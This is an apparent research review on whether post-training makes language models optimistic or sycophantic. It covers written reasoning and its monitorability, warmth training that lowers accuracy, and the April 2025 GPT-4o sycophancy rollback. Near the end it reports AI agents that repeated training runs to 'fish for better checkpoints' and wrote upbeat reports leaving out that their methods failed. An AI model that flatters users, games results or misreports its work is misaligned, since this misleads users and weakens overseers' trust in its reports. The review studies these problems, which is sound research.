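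Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2025), in *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, tried to reduce the optimism of Gemma 2 9B by turning down an internal feature associated with positive sentiment while the model classified company news as positive or negative. The model then classified fewer items as positive, and larger gains in the share price followed those items. This would happen if the model had been too optimistic, but also if it had been well balanced and could tell better news from worse, because a stricter standard for "positive" leaves only the best news. The researchers cite earlier work to link the optimism to post-training, and did not test a base model themselves.

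Forecasts of bad events err in both directions. In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026), GPT-4o made 120 forecasts about conflict in Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland. It never predicted an escalation, so it was right in 115 cases and missed all five escalations, including the one in Israel in October 2023. This doesn't establish that GPT-4o was optimistic, because a forecaster who correctly gave each case a 4% chance of escalation would also have answered "no" every time. A simple statistical model caught all five escalations but, judging by its F1 score, also raised 17 false alarms. Asking GPT-4o for probabilities would have made it possible to tell whether its expectation of peace was reasonable or optimistic.

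In one medical study, a language model was more cautious than specialists. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* compared how well the model and intensive care specialists predicted a dangerous loss of blood flow that can follow bleeding around the brain. The model tended to overestimate the risk in the later phases of the illness, and it rated patients as low-risk much less often than the specialists did, even among patients who never developed the complication.

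The direction of an error can also depend on what people write about a subject. *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (2026) looked at forecasts of whether Russia would capture particular places in Ukraine. Without news articles, the models overestimated the chance of capture by 2 points on average, compared with 3.5 for traders on the prediction market Polymarket. When articles moved a model's forecast towards capture, the change was wrong 64–72% of the time, whereas articles did not worsen forecasts about diplomacy. The study attributes this to coverage that concentrates on offensives. A model that learns from such coverage might be too pessimistic about wars and too optimistic about start-ups without having a general bias in either direction.

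Models also overrate their own abilities. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models kept putting their chance of success above 50% after failing half their tasks. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that instruction tuning worsened the match between confidence and accuracy in six base models. But these results concern models' confidence in their own work, which isn't the same as general optimism, since a model can be very confident that something will go badly.

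### A test that could separate optimism from yes-saying

Questions with known outcomes, which researchers can use to check a model's forecasts, are easy to find. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) draws 3,000 questions in nine subject areas from more than 600,000 that Polymarket has settled. It grades forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened. Squaring removes the sign of the error, so a forecast 20 points too optimistic gets the same penalty as one 20 points too pessimistic. To measure optimism, researchers would have to keep the sign and sort the questions by whether a "yes" is good or bad news.

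Some studies have designed parts of such a test. *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (2025) asks models to choose between escalation, de-escalation, stable conflict and peace, so improvement and deterioration are separate answers. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* proposes giving models the starting information for 200 to 500 completed clinical trials and comparing their predictions of success with the results, but does not do so. A model might remember the result of a well-known trial, so it would be safer to use events from after its training data ends.

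Researchers could then ask about both the good outcome and its opposite, and repeat the questions at each stage of post-training. With a known success rate q, the two formulas from earlier give optimism and yes-saying separately. Suppose the events are grant applications, of which 30% succeed, and the average answers are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Version | Success | Failure | Skew | Yes-saying (a) | Optimism (o) |
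|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 34 | 68 | +2 | +1 | +3 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 42 | 74 | +16 | +8 | +4 |
| After preference training | 50 | 62 | +12 | +6 | +14 |

Supervised fine-tuning biases this model towards answering yes but barely changes its optimism. Preference training then makes it much more optimistic, and it rates the applicants' chances 14 points too high. But Skew, OptimismBench's measure of optimism, falls from +16 to +12 at that stage, which would suggest that the model had become less optimistic.

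## Does the style reach the model's written reasoning?

A forecast that is 14 points too high may already be too high in the reasoning the model writes before its answer. Preference training may not affect this reasoning at all, because models learn to reason at length mostly on tasks with checkable answers. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On DeepSeek's r1*, DeepSeek rewarded R1 for correct answers and for using the right format to separate its reasoning from its answer. DeepSeek didn't score the reasoning itself, except to check that it stayed in one language.

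Some developers deliberately leave the reasoning unscored. OpenAI has a policy against grading it directly, because people read the reasoning to check what a model is doing, and it is less useful for that if the model has learned to write it for a grader. But in 2026 OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded the reasoning in some training runs for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking.

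These accidents probably had little effect on style. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the affected grader handled 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training attempts. OpenAI also tested how much grading it takes to change features of the reasoning, such as how confident it sounds. None of the amounts tested changed those features, and all but one of the experiments used more graded samples than any of the released models had received. Redwood Research finds this convincing for confidence but warns that other features could change faster. Its review mentions no test of cheerfulness.

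### How a preferred style could get in anyway

Style can reach a model's written reasoning through training examples. Before reinforcement learning, developers often train a model to imitate sample reasoning, which an earlier model may have written. If that earlier model was a chat model that habitually opened with "Great question, let's dig in", the new model can pick up the habit along with the reasoning method. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* cites experiments in which goals and values passed from one model to another through written reasoning, even when researchers tried to filter some of them out. It cites them in response to the objection that developers select samples that lead to right answers, so little else should carry over. A manner of speaking seems at least as likely to carry over, since nobody is filtering it out.

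The starting style matters more because later training may add little new. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) cites researchers who argue that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to use reasoning it could already produce.

Style could also spread through the model's weights, because the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer. An adjustment that makes friendly words more likely in answers may make them more likely in the reasoning too. This is hard to demonstrate in commercial models. In *Can reasoning models avoid the most forbidden technique*, Brendan Long reported results that seemed to show that training meant for the answer also changed the reasoning, but later added that accidental training on the reasoning probably explained most of them.

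Finally, training can reinforce a style of reasoning because it tends to come before a well-liked answer. Suppose a model's reasoning calls the user's project strong in 20% of attempts. After such reasoning, the answer opens warmly 60% of the time, and otherwise only 20% of the time. The reward model scores the answer alone and gives a warm opening 0.3 points more, as in the earlier example of upbeat openings. At β = 0.1, a warm opening multiplies an attempt's weight by about 20. The average weights are then

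with encouraging reasoning: 0.6 × 20.1 + 0.4 ≈ 12.5

without it: 0.2 × 20.1 + 0.8 ≈ 4.8

Training multiplies the odds that the reasoning is encouraging by about 2.6, which raises the share of encouraging reasoning from 20% to 39%. Nobody scored the reasoning, and the reward model had no access to it.

Experiments in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, presented at the 2026 ICLR conference, found that rewarding only the final answer can change how a model's written reasoning reads.

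### Reasoning that is hard to read

In some models, the reasoning and the answer read very differently, even though the same weights produce both. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), by a researcher who posts as Jozdien, compared the legibility of 14 models' reasoning. R1, its sister model R1-Zero and another Chinese model, QwQ, often lapsed into nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters, then returned to coherent prose in their answers. The reasoning of Claude models was notably easier to read. Legibility fell as questions got harder, and larger models tended to write less legible reasoning than smaller ones trained in the same way.

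The result for R1 has not held up. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist repeated that part of the experiment for *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, with the same code and the same 100 difficult science questions, three attempts at each. The main change was the company that hosted the model, which was Targon for Jozdien and Novita for nostalgebraist.

| R1 hosted by | Targon (original) | Novita (repeat) |
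|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility, as scored by GPT-4o | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

None of the repeated attempts scored above 5 for illegibility. On the questions where the original reasoning was least legible, 78% of the original answers were wrong, compared with 48% of the new ones. If a host's version of R1 writes more nonsense and gets more answers wrong, the host has probably set the model up badly. Jozdien accepted that faulty setups had contaminated the R1 results and that the paper claimed too much. The repeat didn't cover QwQ. Jozdien expects, without much confidence, that the choice of host affects QwQ less.

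OpenAI's o3 is a better example, because both sides of the dispute described below agree that its reasoning is strange. It repeats words such as "overshadow" and "illusions" where they make no obvious sense. 1a3orn (2025) reports in *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* that "marinade" occurs more than 8,000 times as often in o3's reasoning about science puzzles as in ordinary human text. Raters are unlikely to have preferred this. So training can leave a model with a very different style in its reasoning than in its answers, and a cheerful answer is poor evidence that the reasoning was cheerful too.

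### Why is Claude's reasoning so readable?

Researchers disagree about why Claude's reasoning usually reads like friendly, ordinary English. Bronson Schoen, who has studied o3's reasoning, argues that Anthropic's training pushes the reasoning towards that style, either deliberately or because training on answers also affects the reasoning. Schoen thinks a model rewarded only for results will by default drift from the normal meanings of words, as people do in private notes, so clean and friendly reasoning should make people suspect that the developer has applied some extra pressure.

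Ryan Greenblatt makes a related but different claim in an appendix to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Greenblatt guesses that Claude models put much less of their thinking into writing than OpenAI's models do, largely because Anthropic's training has in effect optimised the reasoning. The post is about accidents in which Anthropic exposed the reasoning to the reward signal, including in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. Greenblatt thinks a more important cause than these accidents is that Claude doesn't strongly distinguish its reasoning from its answer and sometimes does its thinking in the answer, so training on one affects the other. Greenblatt also finds it plausible that the example reasoning used at the start of training plays a part.

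Both nostalgebraist and 1a3orn doubt that reasoning drifts away from ordinary language by default, though they don't claim that Claude's friendly English is the default either. They think there is little evidence about what makes reasoning more or less readable, and that it probably depends on details of each developer's training. In nostalgebraist's view, o3 is an exception. Reasoning from Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and several other families is much closer to normal English, and some of those models are more capable than o3. 1a3orn thinks that the style comes mostly from the text a model learns from before reinforcement learning, and that o3's repetitions are a flaw that better training would remove.

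1a3orn's typology also gives a reason to doubt that drift is purely random. DeepSeek found that rewarding R1 for staying in one language slightly lowered its performance. If drift were purely random, keeping a model to ordinary language should not make it perform worse.

Much of the argument depends on how Claude was trained. *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3* notes that Anthropic applied some optimisation pressure to the reasoning of models before the 4.5 series. Anthropic later said it had stopped, although newer models still learned from reasoning that earlier ones had written. If reinforcement learning always made reasoning less readable without such pressure, nostalgebraist argued, the newer models' reasoning should have become harder to read, but it hadn't.

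The accidents weaken this argument, since they affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 as well as Mythos Preview. Schoen took them as support for the training-pressure explanation. nostalgebraist replied that nobody has shown that accidentally exposing some of the reasoning to a grader, with no instructions about style, makes it more readable. Training on the reasoning may even have made o3's less readable, since Schoen reports that the most repetitive nonsense was far rarer in samples from before o3's safety training.

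nostalgebraist also objected that Schoen's view is hard to test. If unreadable reasoning counts as evidence for it, and readable reasoning is put down to pressure that outsiders can't observe, then no model could count against it. This seems a fair objection as long as developers keep their training records private.

The two sides disagree less about whether later Claude models inherited their style of reasoning from earlier ones. nostalgebraist suggests that the earlier models' reasoning gave the later ones a readable starting point, and Greenblatt also guesses that a good deal carries over in this way. If Anthropic's training had shaped the earlier reasoning to look good, the later models' friendly manner would come from that training even if it was never repeated. But readable English isn't necessarily optimistic, and neither side has measured whether Claude's reasoning is. Sofroniew and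 colleagues found that post-training moved Claude Sonnet 4.5 towards gloomier and more reflective emotions, which is a reason not to assume that Claude's reasoning is optimistic.

### Vestigial reasoning

A model can also learn to repeat a phrase that no one preferred. When an attempt earns a reward, reinforcement learning makes everything in that attempt a little more likely, including words that did nothing to earn it. 1a3orn compares this to an athlete who keeps wearing the socks from a winning game. Researchers call phrases that persist for this reason vestigial reasoning.

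"This looks promising" could be such a phrase. Suppose a model writes it in 20% of its attempts at mathematics problems, mostly when it has found a good approach, so that 60% of these attempts succeed compared with 50% of the others. A program gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. When β is small, the ideal trained model produces almost nothing but correct attempts, and the share of these that contain the phrase is

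0.2 × 0.6 / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 23%

Lowering β further would not change this figure. Training can keep making the phrase more frequent if a reward model scores it highly, but a program that checks answers gives a correct answer the same reward with or without the phrase. Training on checkable tasks should therefore amplify an encouraging tone much less than preference training does.

Real training could go further than this because it continues over many sets of problems. If a developer repeatedly retrains the model on its own successful attempts at new problems, and attempts with the phrase keep their advantage, the odds of the phrase appearing rise by a factor of 1.2 each round. After ten rounds it appears in 61% of attempts. The advantage would probably shrink before then, because a model that writes "this looks promising" more often will also write it about bad ideas. Once the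 advantage is gone, the phrase stops spreading, but the model keeps using it because leaving it out earns no reward unless the developer penalises length. By then, the phrase is unrelated to the model's chance of success.

The same process could just as easily preserve words of doubt. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) fed a trained model's reasoning to its base model one token at a time and recorded which token the base model would have chosen. One group of differences involved words such as "But" and "Wait", which often introduce a correction. If training on checkable tasks makes such words more common, the reasoning could sound less optimistic.

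Some leftover phrases may still be useful. 1a3orn suggests that filler might help a model break out of a repetitive line of thought, and "okay, let's try something else" could do this even if its cheerfulness is irrelevant. Jozdien suspects that even o3-style nonsense helps slightly. In Jozdien's paper, cutting off the reasoning once it became illegible reduced accuracy by 53%. This is a crude test of whether the nonsense helps, because the cut could also have removed useful steps mixed in with it, and a model may do worse simply from having to continue from text it would not normally write.

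### The missing experiment

No study appears to have measured the optimism or sentiment of a model's written reasoning before and after preference training. The closest study is *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025), which trained Llama 3.1 8B to write out its thoughts before answering ordinary chat requests. It used GPT-4.1-mini to find the traits that differed most between the thoughts written before and after reinforcement learning, and then to compare the two versions on 1,024 prompts. Before reinforcement learning, the model tended to plan linearly, with sections and a checklist. Afterward, it returned to its plan and revised it, and its thoughts grew longer. Mood was not among the main differences. Such an open-ended search might have detected a large increase in cheerfulness, but it could easily have missed a modest one.

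A direct test could start from one open base model and train several versions that differ in a single respect:

| Change to the training | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Rewrite the example reasoning in a flat or a cheerful tone | Whether the tone comes from the examples |
| Reward well-liked answers, but adjust only the probabilities of words in the answer | Whether the tone spreads through shared weights |
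| Reward the same answers and adjust the reasoning too | Whether training reinforces reasoning that precedes a well-liked answer |
| Reward only correct answers to checkable problems | Whether the tone changes without any preference data |

All versions would then reason about the same questions, such as the grant application, and the researchers would score how positive or negative each sentence is. They would also record which facts appear in the reasoning, since neutral prose can still leave out unfavourable ones. To separate tone from content, they could give every version the same piece of reasoning and measure how likely each is to continue it with "this looks promising" instead of a neutral phrase.

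Even a clear change in tone would not show that the tone affects the answer. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) discusses how written reasoning can rationalise an answer the model would have given anyway. The researchers would therefore need to edit the reasoning. They could stop the model just before its answer, rewrite the reasoning in an encouraging tone and in a flat one, keeping the facts and steps the same in both, and let the model finish from each version. Reber and colleagues' method of rewriting twice would help cancel out accidental changes. If the difference between the two forecasts varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 15 points, then 400 questions give a standard error of 0.75 points, small enough to detect an average shift of 2 or 3 points.

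Researchers who edit a model's written reasoning should make some of the edits near the beginning and let the model continue from there. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* had a simplified version of the trained model begin the reasoning and a base model continue it, and concluded that most of the improvement from training came from the early part. An encouraging sentence at the beginning might therefore influence which facts the model considers, but at the end it would come too late to do so.

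The experiment also needs an edit to the reasoning that ought to change the answer, such as replacing "30 in 100 succeed" with "50 in 100 succeed". If the forecast rises after this edit but stays the same when only the tone changes, the cheerful wording doesn't affect the forecast and may be vestigial. If the encouraging version also raises the forecast, the tone is contributing to the optimistic judgement. If neither edit has any effect, the forecast doesn't depend on the written reasoning for that question, so the tone of that reasoning can't explain the model's optimism.

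## Is a trained-in tone an alignment failure or harmless presentation?

An alignment failure is, roughly, behaviour that a model's developers and users don't want, or wouldn't want if they understood it. Overrating every grant application fits that definition. The case is less clear when a model estimates an application's chances correctly and adds "What an exciting project!", particularly if raters liked that tone and the developer was happy with it.

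### The case for harmless presentation

The simplest argument that a trained-in tone is harmless is that people choose friendly answers. Chatbot Arena voters usually preferred very positive answers to neutral ones. Better content may explain part of that preference, but the friendliness can't have put many voters off. We normally count it as a success when a company makes a product that suits its users.

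Politeness also helps people communicate. Someone who asks for comments on their first novel and gets a bare list of faults may stop reading before the useful part. A tactful critic can make the same points, keep the writer's attention, and show that the criticism is meant to help.

A more technical argument is that post-training barely changes what a model knows. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had the chat version of Llama 2 7B answer 1,000 prompts, always picking its most probable next token. At each position, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked how it ranked the chat model's choice. The base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%.

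The remaining tokens were mostly stylistic, such as "Hello", "Thank", "glad" and the "Great" of "Great question", along with the language of warnings and refusals. The two models mostly agreed on words that carried facts, which in one answer included "Chihuahua" and the details of the dog's weight and length. Two other pairs of models gave similar results, although their chat versions had supervised fine-tuning but no RLHF.

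Lin and colleagues also got base models to behave like assistants without further training. They put a system prompt and three example answers, written in an engaging style, before each question. In their tests, strong base models with this prompt matched or beat the chat versions of the same models. If three examples can do that, post-training probably teaches a model how to present what it learned in pretraining.

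### What a few words can change

This evidence is good for showing where a model's knowledge comes from, but it doesn't show that the chat model makes the same claims as the base model. At every position, the base model was continuing the chat model's text. Once a chat model has written "You're right, the", a base model will probably go on to agree with the user too, so the later positions count as unchanged. The decision to agree may have taken a single token, and Lin and colleagues found that the two models differ most at the beginning of an answer, where such decisions often occur.

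Some of the "stylistic" tokens also affect meaning. "However" was among the words that post-training changed most often, and it frequently introduces a caveat. The share of changed words is a poor guide to how much the meaning has changed. The third grant answer was wrong, though it differs from the accurate one by only a few words.

### Training models to be warm

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five chat models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, to be warmer and counted their mistakes to see whether tone affects accuracy. They took 3,667 replies from 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations, had GPT-4o rewrite each one in a warmer style while keeping its content, and trained the models to imitate the rewrites. Human raters confirmed that the retrained models came across as warmer.

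The researchers tested the models on questions with known answers. In some versions, the user also mentioned a feeling, showed deference to the model or suggested a wrong answer.

| Questions | Extra errors after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |
| All four sets, adjusted average | 7.4 |
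| All four, user expresses sadness | 11.9 |
| All four, user shows deference to the model | 5.2 |
| All four, user suggests a wrong answer | 11 |
| All four, user suggests a wrong answer and expresses emotion | 12.1 |

The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, so an extra 7 points is a large increase. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which seems to describe the worst combinations of model and question.) In one example, a user who feels down asks whether the Earth is flat and says they think it is. The original model corrects them, while the warm one sympathises and then agrees. Warm models also made mistakes when the user hadn't suggested a wrong answer. A warm version of Llama 70B said how glad it was that a user had asked their question, then told them that many vegetarian foods in shops "can sometimes sneak in hidden meat ingredients".

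Several controls support the conclusion that warmth was responsible:

- **General ability:** The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often.
- **Length:** Warm answers were shorter, at 734 characters on average compared with 877. Adjusting for this only reduced the effect from 7.4 points to 7.0.
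- **Cold training:** The researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations in a terse, neutral style. Error rates changed by between a 3-point rise and a 13-point fall, so fine-tuning by itself doesn't explain the damage.
- **Prompting:** When the researchers simply instructed three of the models to be warm, accuracy also tended to fall, but by less and not as consistently.

Another worry is that GPT-4o introduced factual errors when it rewrote the replies. The earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), gives a reason to doubt this. The researchers made the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones, so most errors from the first rewrite should also be in the cold data. But the models trained on the cold data didn't get worse.

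The earlier version also includes the rewriting instructions, which required more than a change of tone. GPT-4o had to provide "sincere reassurance and encouragement" and validate the user's feelings. Reassurance is often a claim about the future, and a model that learns to validate feelings may also start to validate beliefs. So the experiment tests a particular kind of warmth, which is being supportive whatever the user brings up. Ibrahim and colleagues accept that other ways of making a model warm might not have the same effect. The reply to the panicking speaker showed that a warm answer can be correct.

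The researchers made the models warm on purpose with supervised fine-tuning, so the experiment also doesn't test RLHF. Preference training would reduce accuracy in the same way only if it pushed a model towards the same kind of warmth. It could still help explain why warmth made the models less accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to associate warmth with inaccuracy from human conversation, where people tell white lies to spare each other's feelings, or from raters who rewarded warmth over correctness. All five models had already been through post-training, so the results fit either explanation. Repeating the experiment on base models would help to separate the two. If base models lost as much accuracy, the link would probably come from human writing.

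### How post-training strengthens a user's opinion

The warmth experiment shows that accuracy can fall while general knowledge survives, but it doesn't show how. There is some evidence about how models come to agree with a user's mistake. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* examined attention heads, the model components that copy information from one part of a text to another. The researchers chose science questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly on its own but got wrong when the user named a wrong answer. They ran each question with and without the user's opinion. Then they took one head's output from the run without the opinion, put it into the run with the opinion, and measured how far the model moved back towards its original answer. A score of 0 means no effect and 1 means a full recovery.

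Attention heads in the model's later layers retrieve the answer it is about to give, whether or not the user has expressed an opinion. A few heads in earlier layers carry the user's opinion, which influences what the later heads retrieve. Switching off one of these opinion heads restored the right answer on up to 44% of the questions the model had gotten wrong because of the opinion. It lowered accuracy on questions without an opinion by at most 6 percentage points.

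The retrieval heads and opinion heads already existed in the base model, so post-training did not create them. The ten strongest retrieval heads had almost the same average effect in the base model (0.117) as in the chat model (0.118), but the average for the ten strongest opinion heads rose from 0.051 to 0.116. That rise is probably exaggerated, because the researchers picked the heads that were strongest in the chat model. Across all the early heads, effects were about a third larger in the chat model, and this comparison doesn't depend on which heads they picked.

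This helps reconcile the warmth experiment with Lin and colleagues' results. A chat model can retain all of its base model's knowledge and still give different answers, because it gives more weight to the user's beliefs. The evidence comes from only one pair of 8-billion-parameter models and can't isolate preference training as the cause. The prompts also contained no warmth or flattery. However, amplifying an internal "loving" signal in Claude Sonnet 4.5 made it more sycophantic, which suggests that tone and agreement can also be connected inside a model.

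### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that it had to withdraw within days. The update began rolling out to ChatGPT users on Thursday 24 April and had reached all of them by the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was behaving badly. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

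The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, users' saved memories and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI reports that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but it believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A new signal can make a model more flattering even if nothing is wrong with the old one. In an invented example, the main signal scores a flattering answer 0.5 points below a frank one, while the new thumbs signal scores it 1 point higher. If the main signal has 90% of the weight, the flattering answer is behind by 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.35 points. If its weight falls to 60%, the flattering answer is ahead by 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.1 points. At β = 0.1, training would cut the odds of flattery to about 3% of their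 starting value in the first case and nearly triple them in the second.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said that the model "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style. None of the deployment evaluations measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model despite the testers' concerns because the other results were positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

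The testers' unease about the model's changed tone was a useful warning of a problem that went well beyond tone. OpenAI says the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. A check for positive sentiment could have missed some of the worst behaviour, because a model that fuels anger isn't cheerful.

OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the model's answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". Its published principles for the model already discouraged sycophancy, so this was an alignment failure by OpenAI's own standard. The cause is less certain, because OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and neither of its accounts reports retraining the model without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal.

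### How readers respond

Users who tried the new GPT-4o liked it, which weakens the argument that a style must be harmless if people choose it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested that argument more directly in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). They first collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, using only posts where the forum had voted that the writer was. On average, eleven chat models told the writer that they were not at fault in 51% of these cases.

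In one experiment, 804 people read about a conflict of this kind, followed by an AI answer that either endorsed the person's behaviour or agreed with the forum. In another, 800 people chatted with a model for eight rounds about a real conflict of their own. The researchers had made the model either sycophantic or not. Participants gave ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Difference between the sycophantic and non-sycophantic versions | Written conflict | Own conflict |
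|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the answer's quality | about 9% higher | about 9% higher |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. If raters in preference training have similar tastes, they will reward answers that make people less willing to apologise. The sycophantic answers may have made people less willing to apologise because they mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. This kind of omission can change a reader's judgement even when every statement in the answer is true.

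The experiments have some limits. Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended to do, not what they did. They compared a flattering model with a critical one, without a neutral condition, so part of the difference may come from critical answers persuading people that they were wrong. In the second experiment, nobody knew who had been in the wrong, and some participants may have been right to feel justified.

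One result supports the view that tone is harmless. In the first experiment, the researchers also varied whether the answer sounded human or machine-like, and sycophancy had its effect in both styles. The harm came from the endorsement, so rewriting the answer in a flatter tone would not have prevented it.

A confident tone raises a different problem because it implies that the answer is likely to be right. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) traced models' overconfident wording to RLHF and to annotators' dislike of expressed uncertainty. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, studied how such wording affects readers. They showed bilingual participants hard geography questions with only the beginning of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's...", and asked them to either rely on the AI or look the answer up. Participants relied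 on the AI about 65% of the time when the opening expressed strong confidence.

Whether people rely on confident answers too often depends on the model. In a separate multiple-choice test, GPT-4o's strongly confident answers in English were wrong 11% of the time, so relying on most of them would be reasonable for trivia. Llama 3.1 8B's were wrong 38% of the time in English and 77% in German. Rathi and colleagues multiply these error rates by the rates of reliance to estimate how often people would accept a confident wrong answer, which for Llama 3.1 8B is about 40%, averaged over four languages. This is a projection, because the participants weren't answering the multiple-choice questions and might have learned to distrust a model that was wrong so often.

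Removing confident wording would not necessarily help. Rathi and colleagues note that people tend to rely on plain answers, such as "The answer is...", even more than on emphatically confident ones. Readers can take a flat tone as a sign of certainty, so a developer who removes every "definitely" without adding any "probably" could make them more trusting.

Readers adjust to a style they see often. Expressions of uncertainty are more common in Japanese than in English, and bilingual participants were more willing to rely on uncertain answers in Japanese. They seem to have treated the hedges partly as a convention. People may learn to ignore a chatbot's "Great question!" in the same way, but discounting the hedges made participants more likely to accept answers that the hedges should have warned them about.

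### Upbeat reports about failed work

The risk is greater when readers can't easily check the work behind a report. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave two AI agents, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a better post-training method. The benchmark was a recent method developed by people, which neither agent had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's improvement after adjusting for the extra time it needed, and Sol apparently got this result by copying older ideas. Fable's method did not improve performance.

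The agents' write-ups gave a much better impression. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs, so that chance alone would produce some better scores. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs of a useless method will score about 1.5 points above the method's average. Fable described the repeats in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's omitted them. Both write-ups described the new methods in detail but barely acknowledged the existing work behind them.

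Owen and Bye judge that the agents' write-ups weren't directly untrue but left out that the methods were unhelpful, already known, or both. This kind of optimistic framing does harm because a person has to check everything before using any of it. A dry, technical report can mislead this way as easily as an excited one. The cause is unknown, and Owen and Bye can't tell how far the agents were cheating, confused or incoherent. Preference training could have contributed, but so could rewards for high scores or the habit of overselling in the research papers that models learn from.

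To see how much such reports can mislead, suppose an agent runs 100 experiments and 60 of them succeed. It writes an upbeat report after 90% of the successes and 80% of the failures, which makes 54 upbeat reports on successes and 32 on failures. The chance that an experiment succeeded, given an upbeat report, is

54 / (54 + 32) ≈ 63%

The report should barely change anyone's mind, since the chance was 60% to begin with. But suppose a reader thinks that the agent writes upbeat reports after only 20% of failures. This reader expects 8 such reports instead of 32, and calculates

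54 / (54 + 8) ≈ 87%

Every report could be accurate in its details, but the reader misjudges how often the agent would have sounded upbeat anyway. The same mistake makes the reader too pessimistic about the few experiments with subdued reports, giving them a 16% chance of success when the correct figure is 43%. The errors don't cancel, because upbeat reports are so common. Averaged over all 100 experiments, the reader's estimate is 77%, which is 17 points too high.

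Suppose the reader can build on an experiment, gaining 1 point if it succeeded and losing 2 if it failed. Building on all 86 experiments with upbeat reports gains 54 points and loses 64, for a net loss of 10. A reader who knew the agent's habits would ignore the reports, build on nothing, and break even. If the agent had written upbeat reports after only 20% of failures, building on those experiments would have gained 54 points and lost 16, for a net gain of 38. So sounding pleased about nearly everything isn't harmless even when the reader knows about the habit, because that reader misses out on the 38 points.

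All this assumes that the reader has only the tone to judge by. If the report also states clearly whether the experiment succeeded, a reader who pays attention to the result learns the same thing whatever the tone. Readers can also correct their assumptions if they later find out which experiments worked. This suggests that a cheerful tone matters least in everyday answers that contain the relevant facts, and most in summaries of long tasks whose results nobody checks.

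### Three tests for harm

The evidence so far suggests three questions to ask about any trained-in style.

A developer can test whether the style changes the model's claims by having it answer the same questions in its usual manner and in a plain one, then comparing the errors and forecasts. For example, the chance of winning the grant should be 30% in both versions. The comparison also has to cover omissions, because Epoch AI's agents misled without making directly false statements. To check for these, the developer can list in advance the facts a careful reader would want, such as the number of repeated runs, and count how many appear in each version.

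To test whether the style misleads readers, researchers would have to vary the tone while keeping the claims the same. They could show half of a group the cheerful grant answer and the other half the flat one, then ask everyone how likely the application is to succeed. If people's estimates have a standard deviation of 20 points, 400 people in each half would give a standard error of about 1.4 points for the difference, enough to detect a shift of 4 or 5 points. Asking people which answer they prefer wouldn't show whether it misleads them, since Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred the answers that distorted their judgement. Researchers should also compare both averages with the true figure of 30%, because the flat version might mislead people too.

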